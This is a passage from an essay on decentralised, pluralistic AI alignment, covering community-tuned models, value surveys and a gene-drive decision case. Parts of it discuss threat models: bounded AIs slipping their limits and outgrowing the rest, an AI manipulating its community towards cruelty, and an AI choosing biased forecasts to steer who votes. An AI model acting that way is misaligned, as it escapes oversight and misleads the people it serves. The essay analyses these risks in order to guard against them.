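People choose their public here, as they do in Frey and Eichenberger's competing jurisdictions, and this works best where a choice affects only the people who make it. The proposal also goes partway towards a rule for assigning decisions to publics, because Laukkonen and colleagues think a central authority might be able to manage safety but could never manage flourishing. A recipe for nerve gas is clearly a matter of safety and a taste in poetry one of flourishing. The homeschooling package could be either, since one parent's idea of a good upbringing may be a way of shielding a child from every challenge.

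Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, come closest to matching publics to decisions, using two invented cases. The first is a chatbot that advises voters. They propose that parties, citizens and independent monitors in each country agree on one design, because a separate adviser for each party might leave voters hearing only their own side. The second is a video game whose characters belong to real communities. Without needing anyone else's agreement, each community would train the model that portrays it and could withdraw permission if a storyline was insulting. Dissenting members could also split off, for example as "bankers for Bitcoin".

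The two cases differ because voters share one election, while each community can have its own characters. Peter and Devlin could turn this into a general rule, but they give only examples. They also accept that a community advocating violence shouldn't get a platform. They suggest that game companies moderate the output, but this would let the companies they wanted to weaken decide which communities are acceptable.

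| Proposal | Wishes it uses | What sets the public | Assignment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Green | Present | Four fixed levels | None |
| Sołoducha | Extrapolated, in principle | Cultural cluster | None |
| Tang and Green | Present, after deliberation | A place, practice or group | Local first, escalating when necessary |
| Leibo and colleagues | Present, and changing | Community and setting | None, since authorities overlap |
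| Laukkonen and colleagues | Present, including people's goals for themselves | Mostly choice | Partial: safety may be central |
| Peter and Devlin | Present | How people use the model | Two worked examples |

### Joining small models to a general one

In 2024, Feng and colleagues published one way to build such a system, called Modular Pluralism. It joins a large general language model to several small ones, each trained further on text from one community. When someone asks a question, such as whether shops should open on Sundays, every small model writes a comment on it, and the general model can use these comments to answer in three ways.

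- In Overton mode, named after the range of views that a society treats as reasonable, the general model summarises all the comments.
- In steerable mode, the user names a perspective, and the general model answers from the comment that fits it best.
- In distributional mode, the general model estimates how likely each community is to say yes, then averages these estimates by the communities' shares of the population.

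If three communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a region, and their chances of saying yes are 80%, 40% and 10%, the distributional answer is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54

With equal weights, the answer falls to about 0.43, and with all the weight on the third community, it falls to 0.10. An assignment rule could therefore give zero weight to every community outside the public for that decision. Modular Pluralism would apply such a rule but doesn't supply one.

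The proposal's main attraction is that a neglected community can join without anyone retraining the general model. But each small model learns from what its community has written, and this is the main weakness. The people who write most about politics online are rarely typical, and a village that writes very little would provide little text to train a model on.

Kush Varshney suggested a cheaper version in the same year, which Peter and Devlin adopt for their game characters. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of adjusting a model without changing most of it. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

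W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. A community would train only B and A, and could license them while keeping its data private. Peter and Devlin warn that many communities would still lack the money or skill to do this, and that nobody knows whether such a small adjustment can undo the biases of the underlying model.

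Later work has mostly produced narrower tools. Srewa and colleagues (2025) let groups jointly train a system that predicts their preferences without sharing their individual answers. Laukkonen and colleagues describe CoPE, a fairly small model that checks posts against whatever content policy a community gives it, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works similarly. A forum for cancer patients could use either model to allow frank talk about dying that another forum would remove. But none of these tools determines which community's policy applies when a quarrel spreads across two forums.

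### Whether separate bases would differ

Separate extrapolation bases are worth the trouble only if they would give different answers. The available evidence measures what people say they want now.

*Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with survey answers from 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. AI Frontiers reproduces this result as a warning about models from a single culture. The result is good evidence that GPT represented some publics badly in 2023. It doesn't show that each country needs its own model, because better training on everyone's answers might also have reduced the gap.

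The Community Alignment dataset came out of a larger study in 2025. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all, which of several AI responses they preferred. People's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models did. If every response people compare expresses roughly the same values, those who reject these values have no way to say so. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied responses and published almost 200,000 comparisons.

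Neither study shows whether countries are the right units. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies of cultural values that used a framework the psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from surveys of IBM employees. About 80% of the variation was within countries rather than between them. If that is right, two people from different countries typically differ only about 12% more than two people from the same country. The researchers thought it might make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, or of rich and poor, than of countries. This gives some support to functional publics, though herring crews and fishmongers can share an outlook on work and still have different interests.

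A 20% share can still change decisions. Suppose opinions on some question follow a bell curve in every country, and one country's average is one standard deviation above the typical country's. About 69% of its people would then be on the "yes" side of the world average, compared with about 31% in a country equally far below. If each country followed its majority, the two would choose opposite policies, and each would overrule nearly a third of its people. An AI that acted only on wishes shared by at least three quarters of a group would do nothing in either country.

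In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) group people by their values instead of by country. Each person states how well each option serves each value, how much each value matters, and how far they would compromise. A program then links people whose positions are close enough, and each linked group works towards its own agreement. Links break when an agreement would require too much compromise from someone.

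In one example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car as 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7. The formula treats people who care more about safety as harder to move from their own scores, and the best single score for all four is about 3.1. That suits the second and third friends but hardly represents the first, who could keep a high score if the group made several agreements instead of one.

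They tested the method on data from the European Values Study and from a public consultation, and report that people were substantially better off with separate agreements than with a single one. Part of this gain follows from the method itself, since people usually fit better in a group of people like them. West Basin's water association found much the same when it left out the towns that had voted against it. Separate agreements are useful only to groups that can act separately, as the four friends can by taking two vehicles.

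Extrapolating people's wishes could change any of these figures. Some differences between countries rest on different beliefs about medicine or crime, and would shrink if everyone knew the facts. Others might grow as people worked out what their religion or philosophy implied. Surveys can't show which differences would shrink and which would grow, because they record only the answers people give now. The opinions of Taiwan's groups of ten are probably closer to extrapolated wishes, since the participants had heard each other's arguments. But they had only hours to discuss them, and Yudkowsky has in mind decades of reflection.

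### Who controls the shared model

Most of these designs put community values on top of a general model that somebody else trained. In Modular Pluralism, the general model writes the final answer, so it can tone down a comment that conflicts with its training. If the general model refuses to discuss a subject, a community's settings may not change that. Leo XIV's worry about companies being the highest level applies to every community that shares the model.

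Public consultation has not shifted this control much. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI. Laukkonen and colleagues report that a model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias and did equally well on other tests. But Peter and Devlin point out that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its rules for model behaviour, but it rejected some of the participants' proposals as too risky. Both companies may have had good reasons for these decisions, but they also judged whether those reasons were sufficient.

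According to Peter and Devlin, Varshney calls most commercial customisation superficial for this reason. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, help somewhat because the developer can't take back a community's copy. But the community still inherits values from the original training. Laukkonen and colleagues would start from several different general models, so that no single developer's values underlie all the models built from them. Most communities would need someone else to pay for these general models.

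Chinese law requires AI systems that generate text or recommend content to follow "core socialist values", which the Communist Party defines, and researchers have written tests to check whether they do. This approach treats the nation as the public for every question and lets the Party say what the nation wants, so a Chinese town that disagrees can't choose different values. A village in another country that builds its assistant on a Chinese model might inherit some of those values without having chosen them. The same might happen with an American model. GPT's answers to survey questions resemble Americans' answers, which suggests that a model can acquire a national outlook without any law requiring it.

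### Whether bounded systems can last

The main objection to kami is that they might lose to AIs that operate without limits. Critics compare goal-seeking to a weed that grows through any crack in a capable system. More money, computing power and influence usually help an AI achieve almost any goal. If a few systems pursue these without limit, by design or by accident, they will outgrow the systems that stop when they have enough.

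Suppose there are 1,000 local systems, and each has a 0.1% chance of slipping its limits in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If that one then increases its resources by 10% a month while the other 999 keep to their caps, it will have more than all of them combined in about six years.

Tang accepts that this is the central difficulty, and replies that the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If people invest in technology that favours defence, such as secure software and reliable proof of identity, an AI will gain little by trying to take over and will do better by cooperating. The limits on each kami would be built into it rather than depend on its good intentions.

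Tang also appeals to symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms come to live as one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that wheat domesticated farmers while they were domesticating it, and Tang takes this as a model for how a slower community can align a faster one. But in Harari's telling, the wheat spread across the world while the farmers worked harder and ate worse, and people might end up in the farmers' position in their relationship with AI.

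The reply about defence is stronger, but it works only if somebody notices which system is growing and acts while the others can still stop it. Each kami watches only its own river or forest. West Basin's pumpers solved a similar problem by having a watermaster record how much water everyone took. A body that metered every AI's computing power could do the same without managing any kami's river or forest. But it would need permanent authority over all the kami on that one subject, which is more than Tang's temporary conveners would have.

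### When a community's AI serves cruelty

Another critic imagined a community whose AI had persuaded everyone in it to build slaughterhouses for people and maximise suffering. The critic asked whether other AIs could take over the community or only argue with it, and whether they could argue at all if it had closed its network. They might instead cut off the metals its AI needed or block the sunlight from its solar panels. But a rule that permitted this might also let the cruel community do the same to its neighbours. And if two communities disagreed over something as trivial as paperclips, someone would have to decide whether their values differed enough to justify a blockade.

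The critic had complained that local AIs might lock communities into their present values. Tang answered that any community could rewrite its AI's policy in plain language, and that the AI would respond at once. That helps people who want to change, but in the critic's example the AI has made sure that nobody wants to. Tang also says that people belong to many overlapping communities, so no kami could control a whole person, and that everyone should be able to contest an AI's decisions, inspect its records and leave. These are good protections in a city where someone might belong to a church, a union and a football club, but a closed settlement with a single AI would have none of them unless outsiders insisted.

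Laukkonen and colleagues would anchor AI to values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism. They admit that where values directly conflict, designing an AI means choosing a side. Their proposal amounts to a rights floor, but neither they nor Tang say who may enforce it against a community that rejects it. If each community's AI could judge when a neighbouring community had become too cruel, the cruel community's AI would be entitled to judge too. A standing body with a short list of wrongs to judge, such as killing people or stopping them from leaving, would at least keep that judgment away from the communities in the dispute. Tang's rule that kami escalate when necessary could send such cases to this body, provided that outsiders could also refer them, because the cruel community's AI would never refer its own community.

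## Gene-drive mosquitoes as a test decision

Tang's kami would each look after one place, but some decisions have effects far beyond the place where they are made. A gene drive is a genetic modification that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. If a village released mosquitoes carrying one, the modification could spread through a species that lives across much of Africa.

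Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026) reports that nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, but the research consortium Target Malaria hopes to start field trials by 2030. People still have time to settle who should decide whether to release them.

### How a drive spreads

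A mosquito has two copies of most genes and normally passes on one at random. A gene drive sits on one copy and cuts the other. When the cell repairs the cut, it copies the drive across, so whichever copy the mosquito passes on contains it.

Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a population carry a modification that does no harm. Without a drive, the share stays at about 1%. With a perfect drive, the unmodified share squares itself in each generation, so after n generations it is

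0.99^(2ⁿ)

which is 72% after five generations and 8% after eight. Mosquitoes breed within weeks, so eight generations take well under a year. A real drive would spread more slowly, because it has to travel and because it harms some of the females that carry it.

Target Malaria's gene drive disrupts a gene called doublesex so that females with two copies of the drive can't lay eggs. Males pass it on unharmed. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* (2026) reports that the drive controlled mosquitoes in large cages over a year. A second version, which also produces mostly male offspring, eliminated caged populations.

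Mosquitoes can travel a long way outdoors. In 2019 Huestis and colleagues reported catching malaria mosquitoes in nets hung from balloons over Mali, up to 290 metres above the ground. They estimated that the wind could carry the insects as far as 300 kilometres in a night.

### Who has decided so far

On 11 August 2025, researchers released about 16,000 modified male mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan, a village in western Burkina Faso within about 150 kilometres of both Mali and Côte d'Ivoire. Their offspring were almost all male, and male mosquitoes don't bite. The modification included no gene drive, so it was expected to die out.

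Target Malaria (2025) reports that the villages at its field sites had agreed, and that the national biosafety agency, the environmental agency and an ethics committee had approved. On 18 August the authorities told the team to stop. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, describes police sealing laboratories and searching researchers' pockets for mosquitoes. The government then sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

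The Ministry of Higher Education ended the project on 22 August. It also supervises the biosafety agency, which had approved the release six weeks earlier. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, found no clear reasons in the ministry's announcement, though UA.News later listed biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. So the village could agree to the release, but the national government could end it. The government's decision tells us little about what the nation's people wanted, because its leader, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, took power in a coup in 2022.

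The villages' consent was in dispute for years. In 2018 GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetic modification, published a claim that nobody had consulted the villagers or obtained their consent. The claim appeared seven years before the release, so it doesn't disprove the agreement that Target Malaria reports.

International rules give outsiders some say. Under a 2018 decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity, reproduced in InforMEA's *Synthetic biology*, governments should consider releasing a gene drive only after a case-by-case risk assessment. Where appropriate, they should also seek or obtain the consent of "potentially affected" indigenous peoples and local communities. The Convention's Cartagena Protocol covers modified organisms that cross a border unintentionally. If a release is likely to do significant harm to biodiversity, the country where it happened must notify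 and consult the states it may affect, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Unintentional Transboundary Movements and Emergency Measures*, but those states get no vote.

In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments, conservation groups and indigenous peoples' organisations, also voted on a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. The members rejected it (IUCN, *8th Sitting vote results*, 2025), by a single vote according to GMWatch (2025). They instead adopted a policy of judging each use separately, with 88% in favour, according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation wins* (2025), an account by supporters of the technology. IUCN (2025) says the policy neither supports nor opposes synthetic biology. To prepare it, representatives of 15 member organisations deliberated for a week and made 80 recommendations. The policy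 does not bind Burkina Faso, and a villager in Souroukoudingan could influence it only through a member organisation.

### A release in six steps

No AI follows the procedure below, which is an invented illustration made of parts from the earlier cases.

1. The AI lists the options, such as releasing a drive or relying on bed nets and vaccines.
2. It forecasts whom each option would affect, and how much.
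3. It assigns the decision to everyone affected above a set threshold, much as Held's tests of extensiveness and intensity would.
4. It extrapolates those people's wishes and combines them.
5. It checks the result against a rights floor.
6. Anyone who thinks it chose the wrong public can appeal to a regional panel, with a member from each country where the mosquito lives and an outsider to break ties. The AI waits for the ruling.

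The numbers are invented too. "Effect" is the expected size of the change in each person's life, good or bad, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of each group that would favour a release after extrapolation.

| Group | People | Effect on each | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 1,000 | 40 | 80% |
| Rest of the nation | 20 million | 10 | 45% |
| Rest of the region | 400 million | 2 | 60% |
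| Rest of the world | 7.6 billion | 0.01 | 40% |

The AI can give each member of the public one vote, or multiply each vote by how much the release affects that person. Support for the release under each method is as follows.

| Threshold | Public | One vote each | Weighted by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Village | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | Nation | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | Region | 59% | 57% |
| 0 | World | 41% | 56% |

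When each person has one vote, a simple majority approves the release at a threshold of 20, rejects it at 5, approves it at 1 and rejects it at 0, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the AI instead required three quarters to agree, only the village would approve, and in the other three cases malaria would continue as before.

Weighting changes the outcome only in the last row. The 7.6 billion people outside the region have a combined weight of 76 million, compared with 800 million for the rest of the region. As in the river example, weighting makes the exact cutoff matter less, but someone still has to choose the weights. If the AI scored the loss of a wild species at 0.1 for each distant person instead of 0.01, still a tiny effect, support for the release would fall to 49.7% and it would lose.

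The rights floor is hard to apply here. A villager can claim a right not to live inside an experiment, and a parent next door can claim a child's right to protection from malaria. A floor that gave every potentially affected community a veto would in practice forbid any drive. Suppose 10,000 villages lie in its path and each has a 99.9% chance of consenting. The chance that they all consent is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

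or about 1 in 22,000. So communities can reasonably hold a veto over a trial that stays in their village, but for a self-spreading release they need some other protection, such as compensation or a say in how the trial proceeds.

### The forecaster chooses the voters

The region's score of 2 in the first table is a forecast. Suppose the drive would have an effect of 20 on an average resident if it reached them, and one model gives a 10% chance that it will, which produces the score of 2. If another respectable model gives a 4% chance, the score is 0.8, which is below a threshold of 1. The region then drops out, the nation decides, and the answer changes from yes to no. An AI with a slight tendency to favour or oppose releases could use whichever model supports that tendency and defend its choice as sound science.

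A biased forecast does more damage here than in ordinary politics. If a minister understates the effects of a factory's smoke, voters can find out and vote against him. But a forecast that leaves people out of the public excludes the people with the most reason to check it. The Cartagena Protocol has a similar weakness, because the country where the release happened judges whether harm abroad is likely enough to require a warning.

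Governments do not agree on how to make such forecasts either. In 2024 they welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research. But the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), a draft sent to that October's conference in Yerevan, says there is a lack of clear methods for assessing the effects of new techniques on biodiversity. That sentence was in square brackets, which mark text the negotiators had not agreed on.

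The obvious remedy is to use several independent forecasts. Suppose five teams each have a 20% chance of wrongly putting a group above the threshold. If one team's forecast is enough to include the group, the chance of wrongly including it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

and if three of the five have to agree, it falls to about 6%. But a strict rule also makes it easier to leave out people who belong. A designer could use both rules, so that one team's forecast gives a group advance notice and the right to appeal to the panel, while three teams' forecasts give it a vote.

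The calculation assumes that the teams make separate mistakes. Five models trained on the same wind data might all contain the same error. UA.News reports that Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's public health agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves and own the data. That would make shared mistakes less likely, as well as strengthen sovereignty, provided that the countries downwind could also pay for a team.

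### Options missing from the list

Forecasts only cover the options on the list, so whoever writes the list also influences who votes. If the only choices are a gene drive or nothing, the public may be everyone in the region. If the list includes mosquitoes like those in Souroukoudingan, whose modification fades, a few villages could try them without involving anyone else. A proposal to spend the project's money on bed nets would affect people outside the region, in Congo or Mozambique, who might receive them.

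The comparison also changes with time. Recorded malaria cases in Burkina Faso fell from 10.8 million in 2024 to 7.3 million in 2025, according to TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025*. A gene drive might look less urgent beside the second figure than beside the first. An AI that extrapolated people's wishes perfectly would still get the wrong answer if it told them the alternative was 10.8 million cases a year.

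Including everyone whom any conceivable option might affect leads back to a worldwide public, as Goodin found with the incinerator. A workable compromise is to accept proposals from anyone for a few months, then keep the options that somebody is able and willing to carry out. This gives a good deal of influence to whoever has money. The Gates Foundation supports Target Malaria, while a villager with a better idea for draining ponds may have no such backer. The panel could reserve some money for options without a backer.

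### Slicing and bundling

A sponsor who doesn't want a particular public to make a decision can split the decision into smaller ones. Suppose the threshold for a vote is 1 and a release would have an effect of 2 on everyone in the region. If the sponsor applies for five separate permits, each with an effect of 0.4, no one in the region qualifies to vote on any of them.

Researchers also have honest reasons to go step by step, because each stage tests something before the next adds a risk. According to The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* (2025), Target Malaria's first release in Burkina Faso, in 2019, used sterile males. The males released in 2025 were fertile but had no drive. But a drive's effects aren't spread evenly across the stages. The first four stages might affect one village each and the fifth a continent, although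 the fifth also begins with a few thousand mosquitoes in one village. By then the project would have trained staff, years of results and impatient funders, which would make the fifth stage harder to refuse.

Opponents can broaden a decision to cover more cases. The IUCN motion covered every wild species, so a member who wanted to allow engineered mosquitoes for malaria control but not engineered mice could not vote on them separately. The policy that passed separates such cases again.

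Supporters can combine questions too. In the invented nation, 45% favour a release. If the government offered the release together with free vaccines, and a tenth of the opponents accepted the package to get the vaccines, support would rise to 50.5%. But some questions belong together, as with the dam and the flood wall, so a ban on packages would go too far.

Assigning whole classes of decision in advance would make this harder. For example, a rule could give the region decisions about any organism that can spread by itself, and give the village and the nation decisions about any organism whose modification fades. The region would have to vote before the first outdoor release of a drive, however small, because nobody can undo that step. Laboratory experiments would not need the approval of 400 million people. People would agree to the rule before they knew which project it would help or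 block.

People would then dispute the definitions. Campaigners could argue that the mosquitoes of 2025 belonged with the drives because they were a step towards one. The class should depend on what an organism can do, not on its sponsor's long-term plans, because an independent laboratory can test what it can do. Even then, the drives that some researchers are designing to weaken after a number of generations would fit neither class well.

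The region also needs an institution that the countries concerned belong to. The natural candidate in West Africa is the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), but Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left it in January 2025. A rule that sent these decisions to ECOWAS would have excluded Burkina Faso, where the release took place.

### People born after the release

Burkina Faso's government changed its mind in August 2025 and sprayed the village of Souroukoudingan with insecticide. It could still act because the released mosquitoes carried no gene drive. If they had carried one, spraying might not have stopped it, and a few weeks later the drive might have been too widespread to stop at all. Researchers have built a genetic countermeasure that stopped a drive in caged mosquitoes, but nobody has tested it outdoors, and it would not restore a population that had already collapsed.

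An irreversible release therefore binds people who are not yet in any public. If the region's population doubles in thirty years, at least half of the people living there will have been born after the vote. CEV also leaves them out, because it extrapolates only from the wishes of living people. The living may care about their grandchildren, but they may also discount harms that would occur after they die.

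Refusing a release also does irreversible harm, because children die of malaria in the meantime, but people who refuse now can still approve later. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. The value of waiting depends mainly on how much people expect to learn.

Suppose a release has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Releasing now is worth

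0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

Now suppose that a delay reduces the 10 units to 9. If research during the delay is certain to reveal whether the release would be harmful, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because people can cancel a harmful release. If the research reveals nothing and they release anyway, waiting is worth only 3.1. Waiting is better if the research has more than an 18% chance of revealing the answer. If nobody does any research during the delay, more people die and there is no benefit from waiting.

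Irreversibility is, up to a point, a good reason to consult a wider public. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who notices a problem, and a drive that can't be recalled may eventually reach people whom the first forecast left out. But adding 7.6 billion people from elsewhere doesn't add anyone from the future, and a teenager in Mali is probably a better guide to what Malians will want in 2056 than an adult in Norway is. In the invented example where each person has one vote, widening the public from the region to the world turns a yes into a no, and the deciding votes come from people who mostly face no risk of malaria.

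So it seems better to widen the public to everywhere the mosquito could plausibly carry the drive, but no further. The rest of the world could be allowed to delay a release once, for perhaps two years, if it paid for research into a named risk. It should not be able to refuse a release indefinitely on behalf of people who would die without it. The region would still have to take later generations into account, perhaps by giving extra weight to its youngest adults or by requiring more than a simple majority.

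Review dates are useful before a gene drive is released. A permit could lapse after a year unless renewed, so a decision based on 10.8 million cases would not stay in force for long after the figure had fallen to 7.3 million. The AI would then have to extrapolate the public's wishes again, using current facts and including people who had since become adults. A fixed date also gives researchers more protection than they have when a government can approve a project in July and raid it in August.

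After a release, a review panel can decide whether to try a countermeasure, who pays for any damage and whether other countries should go ahead. Adetifa raised liability and the possibility of stopping a release as questions for African governments. Because the panel could not make the sponsor recall the mosquitoes, the sponsor could set aside money for compensation before the release.
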